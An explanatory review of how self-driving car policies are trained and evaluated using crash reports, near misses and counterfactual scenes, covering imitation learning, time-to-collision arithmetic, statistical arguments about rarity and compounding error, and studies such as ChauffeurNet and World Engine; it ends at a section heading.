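# Training self-driving cars on crash reports and near misses

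## Driving policies, crash reports and near misses

A driving policy is a learned program that turns what a vehicle, called the ego vehicle, senses into a planned path or a control action such as steering or braking. Its inputs are typically camera images, the vehicle's speed and a navigation instruction ("turn left"). Its output is often a path for the next few seconds, which a simpler controller then follows. Most policies learn from recordings of people driving. Because people seldom crash, nearly all of these recordings are incident-free data, meaning they contain no crashes and few or no near misses. They show a lot about ordinary driving but little about how close to danger an action can come before it fails. Some researchers have therefore turned to crash reports, near misses and altered versions of both.

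### Learning by imitation

The usual first stage of training is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it in a general form. The data are N pairs, each with an observation oᵢ (what the sensors registered) and a target yᵢ (what the human then did). Training looks for the parameters θ of the policy π that make the average mismatch L as small as possible:

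minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

For many policies, L is a distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human drove. The formula has no term for kerbs, pedestrians or other cars, which enter it only through their effect on what the human did.

The method has a well-known weakness, which *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) traces to a mismatch between training and use. Training reduces error in situations that the human reached, but once the policy drives, its own small errors carry it into situations that the human never demonstrated, where it may err more. A car that drifts off the centre of its lane sees the road from a slightly unfamiliar angle, steers a little worse and drifts further. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for one policy at junctions. Its plan strayed outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path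 in 2–3% of frames when they placed it where the human driver had been, and in 12% when it continued from positions it had reached itself.

### Time to collision and the safety limit

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 30 m ahead has a time to collision of 2 s. The measure goes back to Hayward in 1972, according to *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023), and in its simplest form it assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed.

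The car can brake at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s it needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop, and every second of delay before braking adds 15 m.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.75 m | stops with 11.25 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 26.25 m | stops with 3.75 m to spare |
| 0.75 s | 30 m | stops just at the other vehicle |
| 1 s | 33.75 m | hits it at about 6.7 m/s |

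The car has 15 m left when braking begins, so the impact speed in the last row is √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15) ≈ 6.7 m/s.

The safety limit is the boundary between actions that still avoid a crash and actions that no longer do. In this scene, with full braking, it lies at a delay of 0.75 s. For any car approaching a stopped vehicle at speed v, with braking rate a, the condition for avoiding a crash is

delay + v/(2a) ≤ time to collision.

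In the example, v/(2a) is 1.25 s, which leaves 0.75 s of the 2 s for delay. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it leaves 0.125 s. At 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, the time to collision is again 2 s, but v/(2a) is 2.5 s, so braking at 6 m/s² is too late even with no delay. Whether a given time to collision is long enough to avoid a crash therefore depends on speed and grip.

A near miss is an event that came close to a crash, and identifying one requires a threshold for how close. Thresholds on time to collision range from 1 to 3 s across studies, according to *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023), which uses 1.5 s for human drivers and 0.75 s for connected automated vehicles. In the example with a half-second delay, the time to collision falls to about 1.1 s during braking, then rises as the car slows. Under these two thresholds, that stop counts as a near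 miss for a human driver but not for a connected automated vehicle.

NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, instead defines a near-crash by the manoeuvre, as "any circumstance that requires a rapid, evasive maneuver", and puts near-crashes at roughly 10 to 15 times the number of crashes. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses a wider notion, the traffic conflict, in which road users approach each other so closely that they risk colliding if neither changes course. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) found about 20,000 conflicts for each crash. Because these two official definitions give such different ratios, a claim that a policy was trained on "near misses" means little unless the threshold is stated.

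The example also shows that imitation can overlook the difference between stopping early and crashing. Suppose the human in the recording brakes after 0.5 s, while one plan brakes after 0.2 s and another after 0.8 s. The first plan stops the car 4.5 m short of where the human stopped. The second would stop it 4.5 m beyond that point, but the car hits the other vehicle at 3 m/s first. Measured by distance from the human's stopping point, the two errors are equal.

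### Reinforcement post-training

Reinforcement post-training starts with a policy that has already learned to drive by imitation. The policy tries out plans, usually in simulation, and each plan receives a reward, a number that falls with collisions or leaving the road and rises with progress. Training then makes high-scoring plans more likely. In Yang and colleagues' notation, it maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, λΩ(θ), which often keeps the policy near its starting point so that it retains its existing driving ability. They count this as one of four families of post-training. The other three train the policy with a stronger teacher, train it on pairs of better and worse plans, or leave it unchanged and pick the best of several plans while driving.

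A popular variant draws a group of plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the braking scene, a plan with a 0.5 s delay and one with a 1 s delay get very different rewards, and the policy learns from that difference. On an empty road, all the plans score about the same, so the policy learns almost nothing. Yang and colleagues describe this as especially common in driving, because policies newly trained by imitation stay close to the demonstrations and nearly every plan gets full marks in routine scenes. Reinforcement learning therefore still needs dangerous scenes, because the policy can learn the safety limit only where some of the plans it tries cross it.

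Reinforcement post-training of a policy that drives from camera images also takes a lot of computation, because a simulator must render new images as the car moves. Training on many rendered frames may also fit the policy to the appearance of the simulator's images. *OPTED* (2026), which proposes a procedure that needs less computation, states that nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement post-training of such policies at the scale that superhuman driving requires.

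### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test scores a policy's plans against a fixed recording. The policy receives a moment from the recording and proposes a path, but the next moment comes from the recording regardless of that path. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the proposed path, and the policy plans again from the new sensor data. Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, but they cannot show errors building up or whether a policy recovers from them.

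The oldest open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance from the human's path, with the defect just described. *NAVSIM* (2024) replaced it with the PDM Score, now a standard figure in the field. The policy commits to a 4 s plan from one recorded moment, and a simple simulation moves the ego vehicle along it while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

PDM Score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

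with each part between 0 and 1. An at-fault collision with another road user, or leaving the drivable area, brings the whole score to zero. The time-to-collision part is all or nothing: it drops to 0 if the value falls below a set threshold at any instant of the plan. A plan that fails only this check keeps 7/12 of the marks, about 0.58, whether it missed the other car by a few centimetres or barely crossed the threshold. The score registers that a plan came near the safety limit and says nothing about how near.

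These scores also show how undemanding ordinary driving is. On unfiltered recordings, a car that only held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, while human drivers scored 91. Removing trivial scenes and those with faulty labels lowered the car's score to 22 and raised the humans' score to 95.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results using rank correlation, where 1 means that both tests put the methods in the same order. Displacement error had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop results across seven methods, too weak to distinguish from chance. The PDM Score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, which is strong but comes from a very small sample. There were also exceptions, such as SafeDrive, a cautious planner that ranked third by PDM Score but fifth in the closed-loop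 test, which penalised slow driving.

An average over all kinds of driving can still hide a specific failure. Gao and colleagues tested only turns at junctions. Four leading policies planned 86–95% of them successfully on NAVSIM. In closed-loop simulators reconstructed from real recordings, the same four passed only 9–68%, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Most of the failed turns involved no other vehicle. Raising an open-loop score therefore does not show that a training method prevents crashes. Some closed-loop failures are also simply bad steering, which training on records of other people's collisions is unlikely to fix.

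### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a version of a recorded event with one thing changed. Researchers use the word for at least three procedures, each of which needs different evidence. The recorded event here is the near miss above, in which the driver braked after half a second and stopped 3.75 m short.

Changing the ego vehicle's action means, for instance, making the driver brake after 1 s. The stopped vehicle stays where it was, so the outcome, a crash at 6.7 m/s, can be calculated. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) applied this kind of change to 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in abruptly. The study removed the human driver's braking and let the ego vehicle continue at constant speed. It crashed in 24 cases, but in the other 14 the cars would have passed without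 touching, so an event labelled a "near-crash" might not have ended in a crash even if the driver hadn't braked. The study then substituted a driver model from a United Nations regulation, meant to represent a "competent and careful" human, and the model crashed in three of the events in which real drivers had avoided a crash. In all these simulations, the other car kept to its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle did. That assumption is harmless for a parked vehicle but doubtful here, because the other driver might have looked in the mirror and swerved back.

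When other people would have reacted to a different action, researchers increasingly use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop after a given action. Yang and colleagues say these models are attractive because they provide feedback on actions that nobody took in the recording. They add that realistic pictures are not enough, because the model must also correctly predict what determines the reward, such as whether the cars collide and how the other drivers respond.

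One can instead change another road user's behaviour and keep the ego driver's reaction the same. If the other driver stops 5 m sooner, the gap is 25 m. The ego driver still needs 26.25 m to stop, and hits the vehicle at about 3.9 m/s. This method can produce any number of dangerous scenes. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) discusses training a model to steer the surrounding vehicles into adversarial manoeuvres for this purpose. In HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, a quarter of the scenarios contain a car steered to collide with the ego vehicle. It is difficult to keep such scenes plausible. A replay of the human's recorded drive, which cannot react to inserted traffic, scores 0.88 in HUGSIM without that traffic and 0.15 with it. A crash in such a scene may be due to a fault in the policy, or to an attacking car that no careful driver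 could have avoided.

The third procedure uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Someone shows it the view from the ego vehicle and asks what would have happened if the driver had waited another half second. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) similarly has a model weigh alternative manoeuvres. This procedure needs no simulator, and the answer can draw on general knowledge of how people drive. But the procedure does not compute the 33.75 m. The model may correctly predict that the car would have hit the vehicle, but also predict a collision for a delay of 0.7 s, when the car would have stopped in time.

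### What a crash report offers a policy

A crash report is an official or company record of a crash, usually a set of coded fields and a written narrative. For the example with the one-second delay, an American narrative might read: "V1 was travelling eastbound in the right lane. V2 was stopped ahead in the same lane. The front of V1 contacted the rear of V2." The writer, an outsider who arrived afterwards, numbers the vehicles and uses compass directions.

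A camera-based policy cannot learn from this narrative as it stands. Imitation learning needs pairs of observations and actions, and the narrative has no images to serve as observations. It also doesn't describe the action precisely enough, because a quarter-second delay made the difference between stopping and crashing and the text gives no timings. Someone must first translate the account, for example by rewriting it from the ego vehicle's point of view, as Patrikar and colleagues did, or by rebuilding the scene in a simulator. Each translation adds details that are not in the report.

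Plain imitation trains a policy to copy what the driver did, so even a perfect recording of a crash is unsuitable for it. Crash data become useful only with a method that can treat an action as one to avoid, such as a reward or a comparison with a better plan.

### Three open questions

The braking example suggests that incident-free training can leave important gaps, but it is only one example. A policy that has learned distance and speed well from ordinary traffic might work out the limit without ever seeing anyone cross it. Settling the question requires statistical argument and experiments that compare ordinary recordings with rare scenes, which are recordings of uncommon situations where current policies tend to fail.

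Real incidents might fill any gaps. Near misses often come with video and speed data, but they only include cases where someone reacted well enough to avoid a crash. Crash reports cover cases where the reaction wasn't good enough, but they are mostly prose.

Training on synthetic data can pass a world model's errors on to the driving policy. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that the car in the example will stop safely after a one-second delay. A policy trained on that prediction learns that the delay is acceptable, and testing it in the same world model will not reveal the mistake. The opposite error teaches the policy to brake hard for hazards that do not exist, which endangers the driver behind on a busy road.

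## Statistical arguments that incident-free data leave gaps

Researchers have given three reasons to expect that incident-free data leave gaps. Dangerous events may be too rare to learn from, a policy's own mistakes take it into situations its data do not cover, and recordings of good driving contain no bad driving for comparison.

### Rarity

At each step of training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of recorded situations, calculates how the network's parameters should change in response to each one (the gradient), and applies the average. If only a tiny fraction of situations carry information about danger, the average comes almost entirely from situations that don't. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". It gets worse as driving policies improve, because a safer policy has fewer dangerous events to learn from. They write that standard remedies for unbalanced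 datasets can handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds a million to one.

Their theorem compares two ways of averaging. Let Y be one component of the gradient for a single situation, μ its mean, and P the fraction of situations that are critical. Suppose that the gradients from normal situations cancel out on average. Dropping them then leaves the mean unchanged and removes their noise. For a batch of n situations, the variances are

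using every situation: (E[Y²] − μ²) / n

using only critical situations: (E[Y² · 1_B] − μ²) / n

where 1_B is 1 for a critical situation and 0 for a normal one. If critical gradients are typically about as large as the others, E[Y² · 1_B] equals P · E[Y²], and the first variance is at least 1/P times the second. With one critical situation in 1,000, averaging away the extra noise takes 1,000 times as many samples. Liu and Feng write this factor as 10^r, where r = −log₁₀ P, and describe the growth as exponential. It is exponential in r, but in terms of P it is simple inverse proportion.

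Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The first suits their main application, generating adversarial traffic, because uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to do that. The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together for a policy that learns to drive by imitation. Critical and routine scenes are most likely to produce gradients of similar size at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But at that stage the policy learns nearly everything from ordinary recordings, including how to stay in its lane, so the gradients from those recordings don't cancel. Later in training, those gradients roughly cancel, but by then critical scenes probably produce larger gradients than routine ones, which makes the factor smaller than 1/P.

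Discarding normal situations does not add critical ones to the data. If one situation in a million is critical, a batch of 1,000 will nearly always contain none. The relative error of the filtered average is at least about 1/√(nP), where n is the number of situations sampled before filtering and P is the probability that a situation is critical. The same expression, with P as the probability of a crash, limits how precisely anyone can estimate a crash rate.

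Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, derive it for crashes. Each moment of driving produces a crash with probability p. The natural estimate of p is the number of crashes divided by the number of moments, N. If the moments are independent:

- the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p)
- the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/N
- the standard error divided by p is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small.

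If each of N independent observations has a small probability p of containing a crash, the best unbiased estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). This limit follows from Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. Np is the expected number of crashes, so the precision depends on how many crashes the data contain. With p at one in a million and N at 100 million, Np is 100 and the error is about 10%.

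Li, Cao and colleagues put p between one in a billion and one in a million. If p is one in a billion, the same 100 million moments contain 0.1 crashes on average, and the error is above 300%. About nine in ten datasets of that size would contain no crash at all. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100 billion moments.

An overall crash rate with an error of 10% is of little use for training a policy, which must distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones in each situation. If the 100 crashes fall evenly across 100 kinds of situation, each kind has one crash, and the error in its crash rate is 100%. The problem is worse when the data omit relevant conditions. In the braking example, the driver could safely delay by up to 0.75 s on a dry road but only 0.125 s on a wet one, so in a dataset that omits grip, a safe delay and a fatal one can have the same description.

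This calculation treats each kind of situation as a separate problem, as if nothing learned about lorries applied to vans. Liu and Feng point out that people, who do transfer such lessons, typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and list better generalisation as a possible remedy, alongside more data on rare events. The rarity of crashes limits what can be learned by counting them, but a policy that has learned how speed, distance and braking are related may need very few crash examples.

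### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage a policy can do by drifting from the human expert's path, and this limit grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. If a policy differs from the expert with probability ε per step in situations that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then the policy's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

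The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because one mistake can cause errors at every later step. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if one mistake did not lead to others. If the first mistake puts the policy in a situation so unfamiliar that it errs at every remaining step, the average is about 5, which is within the bound of 10. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average and roughly quadruples the second.

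The second paper also introduced a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first trains on recordings of the expert. Then it drives, and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These examples join the dataset, the policy trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Giving an ordinary imitation learner more laps by a human expert did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the imitation learner often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, leaving no examples of how to get clear of an obstacle at close range. In both games,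 adding more good demonstrations did not supply the missing examples, although the controllers were simple linear ones and mistakes in a game are harmless. With a real car, the same procedure means letting a half-trained policy get into dangerous situations, which is a strong reason to do it in simulation.

DAgger guarantees that the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the policy reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. This is true of a car slightly off the centre of its lane, but not of one that has waited longer than 0.75 s in the braking example, because no expert can stop it in time. The guarantee is therefore weakest at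 the safety limit, where one wrong action adds the most to the total cost.

Later work disputes how common quadratic growth is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can avoid it when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, be able to represent the expert, and train with a logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert then grows at most linearly with T, and without further assumptions an interactive method such as DAgger cannot improve on that bound. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse.

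Those proofs require the policy to match the expert's exact action with high probability. This is feasible for a chess move, but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with T, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the expert's recordings. The correction that steadies one system destabilises the other, so a learner that imitates the expert well will be wrong in one of them.

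The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time with no randomness, or only simple randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a policy can avoid the problem by committing to several actions at once, or by drawing its actions from a learned and possibly complicated distribution, as diffusion policies do. Driving policies that plan several seconds ahead do something similar to committing to several actions, at least until they replan. Plain imitation also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the exponential result as a reason to change how experts collect data.

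Junction measurements by Gao and colleagues showed that compounding error occurs in current driving policies. Correcting it calls for recordings of recovery from slightly wrong positions. Near misses include a recovery, because someone braked or swerved in time, but crash reports don't. This argument therefore supports collecting near misses much more than crashes, and ordinary driving with deliberate small deviations might work just as well.

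### Missing contrast

Suppose a human driver passes a parked lorry with 1 m to spare on an otherwise empty road. One plan passes it with 2 m, and another scrapes along its side. Both plans are 1 m from the human's path, so they get the same penalty, like the early and late stops in the braking example, although the first is only unusual and the second is a crash. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) base their method in *DriveDPO* on this objection.

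Changing the form of the loss does not help. Some policies assign a probability to each plan on a fixed list, and training minimises −ln(probability of the human's plan). If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.105, whether the remaining 0.1 goes to the wide pass or to the scrape. This matters because real learners, unlike a perfect one, always leave some probability on plans the human didn't choose. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) says that expert recordings supply "few explicit comparisons with nearby unsafe alternatives".

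A large dataset of recorded driving shows which actions people avoid, but not how much worse one is than another. Among thousands of drivers, hardly any scrape a lorry while passing it, and hardly any crawl along an empty motorway at 15 km/h, although the scrape is far worse. This gap matters most when the usual action is unavailable, for instance when something blocks the lane and the policy has to choose between two actions that nobody in its data took.

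Training data can supply the contrast without a real crash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, took recorded human paths and shifted them sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. For the forward shifts, they aimed for a gap of 0.5 m in one version and overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m in three others. A simulator labelled the shifted paths, which were then used to train a model that picks the best of several plans. The reasoning is that a model needs examples on both sides of a boundary to learn where it lies.

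The gain was small, at 0.3 to 0.4 points on an extended version of the PDM Score. This may be because the two planners in the study already proposed many bad plans to contrast with good ones. One planner failed the collision check on 8% of its plans, and the other on 17%.

Shang and colleagues also work from ordinary recordings. They pair a safe plan with an unsafe one as close as possible to it or to the human driver's path, and train the policy to prefer the safe one. Both methods work where geometry determines the outcome, as with a parked lorry or a kerb. But the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so the policy learns nothing about how a driver responds to someone cutting in. The missing-contrast argument for using real incidents is strongest here, because they could supply that information.

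### Adding near misses to the count

*Simulating the Unseen* proposes a way round rarity, which is to count near misses as well as crashes. It defines a near miss as a moment without a crash for which a model estimates the probability of a crash to be above some threshold τ. If such moments make up a fraction α of the data, the rate of informative events rises from p to p + α, and the relative error falls to

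1/√(N(p + α)).

If near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes, N(p + α) in the earlier example rises from 100 to 100,100, and the error falls from 10% to about 0.3%.

The arithmetic is right, but 0.3% is the error in p + α, the rate of risky events. Getting back to the crash rate takes another quantity, the chance c that a risky event is a crash:

p = (p + α) × c.

In the example, c is 1/1,001. Suppose someone estimates it from the same data, dividing the 100 crashes by the 100,100 risky events. Multiplying the two estimates gives

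(risky events / N) × (crashes / risky events) = crashes / N.

The near misses cancel, and the result is the original estimate with its original error of 10%.

The alternative is to take c from another source, such as an earlier study or a model. Suppose the value from that source is twice the true value of c. The true crash rate in the table is 1 per million.

| Moments recorded | Error from counting crashes | Error in the rate of risky events | Crash rate inferred from risky events |
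|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 0.3% | 2 per million |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.03% | 2 per million |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.003% | 2 per million |

More data make the answer more precise without making it less wrong. The sampling error shrinks towards zero and the estimate settles on 2p.

A rough value of c can still be useful when crashes are almost absent. If crashes occur once per billion moments, an estimate based only on the crashes in 100 million moments has an error of over 300%. Near misses at 1,000 times that rate would give about 100 events, and an estimate based on them would be better even if it were wrong by a factor of two. If it were twice the true rate, the advantage would disappear once there were enough data to expect more than about one crash.

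The choice of threshold is a further problem, because lowering τ counts more moments as near misses and so reduces the error calculated from the formula. At a threshold of zero, every moment counts, p + α is 1, and the rate of "risky" events has no sampling error, but it provides no information about crashes. The definition is also circular, because the model that identifies near misses must already estimate crash probabilities, and crash data are too sparse for it to learn them. *Simulating the Unseen* acknowledges much of this in its main text, describing existing near-miss measures as reliable for ranking events by severity but unreliable for absolute risk, since many events with a time to collision under 1.5 s end safely.

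### What is known about the conversion

Traffic researchers have worked for decades on converting counts of conflicts into expected accidents. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, set out a statistical method for judging whether conflict counts measure safety at all. The Swedish technique, developed in the 1970s, grades each conflict by the speed of the road user who first takes evasive action and the time then left before a collision. Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in their manual *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, report that serious conflicts have a strong statistical relation with police-reported accidents. They write in one place that serious conflicts convert into expected accidents "with a reasonable accuracy", and in another that the conversion is "not very accurate".

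Extreme value theory estimates crash frequency from conflicts without assuming a fixed conversion rate. The analyst fits a curve to the most dangerous observed conflicts and extends it to a time to collision of zero, which represents a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this method because it needs no crash records and has predicted crash frequency better than regression in earlier studies. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that the method assumes the process is smooth enough to extend to levels that nobody has observed.

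The estimate of c is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the number of events halves with every 0.15 s reduction in time to collision. Going from 1.5 s to zero takes ten halvings, so about one event in 1,000 is a crash. If the number actually halves every 0.165 s, about one in 550 is a crash. A 10% error in the slope therefore produces a nearly twofold error in c.

Even a good estimate of c applies only to the drivers who produced the data. A policy that reacts faster than people but sometimes fails to recognise a cyclist will turn a different share of risky events into crashes. Near misses may also differ in kind from crashes.

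Near misses are still useful for training. A policy can learn that a delay of 0.8 s ends in a crash in a particular scene without data on how often such scenes occur. A near miss supplies a scene that came close to a crash, and a simulator can try the actions that would have caused one. Converting near misses into a crash probability matters when someone has to decide how cautious the policy should be, because that means weighing lost time against the probability of a crash.

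### The size of the gap

These arguments cannot show how large the gap is in a real policy. The quadratic bound is an upper limit, and a particular policy may fall far below it. The formula 1/√(Np) applies to the estimate of a rate, and a driving policy is not such an estimate. If an imitation loss scores a wide pass and a scrape the same, that shows only that this part of training does not distinguish them. The network may have learned the difference elsewhere, such as from earlier training on text and video. For the same reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* treats a low error on held-out recordings as necessary but insufficient evidence of driving ability.

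Suppose the drivers in a dataset never brake harder than 3 m/s². Stopping from 15 m/s at that rate takes 37.5 m. A policy that learns this rate as the car's maximum will treat a collision with a stopped vehicle 30 m ahead as unavoidable, although full braking at 6 m/s² would leave more than 11 m to spare. A second policy trained on the same recordings might have learned from earlier training that cars can brake this hard. Both could imitate the ordinary stops equally well, so telling them apart would require testing them 30 m from a stopped vehicle.

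## Experiments comparing ordinary driving data with rare and dangerous scenes

If incident-free data leave gaps, a policy trained on dangerous scenes should crash less than one trained on ordinary driving. A clean test would change only the training scenes. Most studies also change the training method, usually by adding a reward, so the effect of the scenes has to be estimated from comparisons within each study.

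### Early experiments at Waymo

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at Waymo, the robotaxi company, on about 30 million examples from some 60 days of expert driving. The policy planned its path from a top-down drawing of the scene rather than from camera images. A separate perception system made the drawing, with boxes for other road users. When trained by imitation alone, the policy would get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it.

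Drawings are easy to alter, so the researchers took a recorded path, shifted the ego vehicle by up to 0.5 m in each direction at the midpoint, turned it by up to 60°, and fitted a smooth path through the new position. Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers kept these on purpose. They added losses that penalised overlap between the ego vehicle's planned position and other objects or the roadside. In the final version, they dropped the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples.

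The study compared five versions of the policy in 20 simulated encounters with a parked car. Four versions hit the car about half the time: plain imitation, the version with altered paths, the version that added the collision loss, and a version that gave imitation half its usual weight. The fifth, which sometimes switched imitation off, hit the car in 10% of the encounters. The synthetic collisions helped little here when every example also trained the policy to copy the path. The altered paths helped more directly with drifting out of lane. Plain imitation recovered in none of 20 tests, while every version trained on altered paths recovered in at least half. The tests were small, and the parked-car encounters used only four locations, but the results fit the idea that imitation needs examples of recovery.

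*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used difficult real recordings instead of synthetic collisions and added reinforcement learning. The researchers cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A classifier then estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash if it drove each segment in simulation. The reward fell when the self-driving car came within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge.

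The study trained each method on all the recordings and again on the hardest tenth of them. A car fails if it collides or leaves the road within the ten seconds, and its progress is the distance it covers relative to the human driver. In closed-loop imitation, the car learns to drive like a human while acting in a simulator, with no explicit penalty for crashing.

| Method | Training recordings | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
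|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | all | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Plain imitation | hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Plain imitation | hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | all | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Closed-loop imitation | hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Imitation and reward | all | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Imitation and reward | hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

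With the method held fixed, training on 400,000 harder segments instead of the full set of 6.4 million reduced failures in the hardest scenes by 30–42%, even for plain imitation, and did not raise failures across all scenes. This is close to a clean test of difficulty, but the hard segments came from a separate period of driving, so difficulty was not quite the only difference. Plain imitation trained on only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, did worse on ordinary driving than when it was trained on the full set.

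The study's headline figure is a 38% reduction in failures in the hardest scenes, from 4.21% with closed-loop imitation to 2.59% with the combined method. Across all scenes, however, imitation had the lower failure rate, 2.45% against 2.81%, and the combined method also covered noticeably less ground. The simulator may explain part of this reversal. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so a car following the ego vehicle could not brake if the policy slowed down. The researchers examined 40 failures of each policy and found that 15 of the combined policy's failures were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. They also found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without much harm to safety.

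### How World Engine makes dangerous scenes

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of further training a policy that already drives from camera images. The team, mainly from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, used nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, for its public experiment. The base policy, which picks its path from a fixed list, was trained by imitation on half of a standard set of 103,288 scenes.

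World Engine first looks for failures in those same training recordings. The base policy plans a path for each scene, and a simple simulator moves the self-driving car along it while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The scene counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road. The search found 5,340 such scenes, about a tenth of the recordings the policy had trained on. This particular policy handles them badly, but they are common enough that a human driver might find many of them unremarkable.

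The next step is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a great many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software adjusts each blob's position, shape, colour and opacity until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones. It can then render the place from new viewpoints. World Engine fits moving vehicles separately from the background, so it can move or remove them. A policy can therefore leave the recorded path and still receive plausible images.

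The other road users need new behaviour as well. World Engine generates it with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and turns it step by step into paths for everyone in the scene, given the map and their earlier movements. It makes variations in two ways:

- It shifts the end points of the ego vehicle and nearby road users by up to 1 m and generates new paths to match, which gives a slightly different version of the same encounter.
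- It picks one of the vehicles nearest the ego vehicle and gives it almost the same destination as the ego vehicle, so that it cuts in or competes for the same space.

World Engine makes counterfactual variations of a scene by changing other road users' behaviour. A filter throws out paths that leave the road or start with an unavoidable collision. World Engine can make about ten variations that pass this filter before moving to the next scene.

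Finally, the policy trains on a mixture of recorded and simulated driving, with extra attention to moments close to failure. In slightly simplified notation, the training looks for the policy π that maximises

expected [total reward − λ × Σ KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where π_ref is the original policy and λ sets the price of moving away from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two policies spread probability over their possible actions. Suppose that the original brakes with probability 0.1 in some scene and otherwise keeps its speed. Raising that probability to 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.15, and raising it to 0.9 gives 1.76. A large change is worthwhile only where it earns a lot of extra reward, such as in scenes where the original would have crashed.

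The reward has almost the same formula as the PDM Score, so a better score after training shows that the policy learned to increase its reward. It does not provide independent evidence that the reward measures good driving.

### Results on the rare scenes

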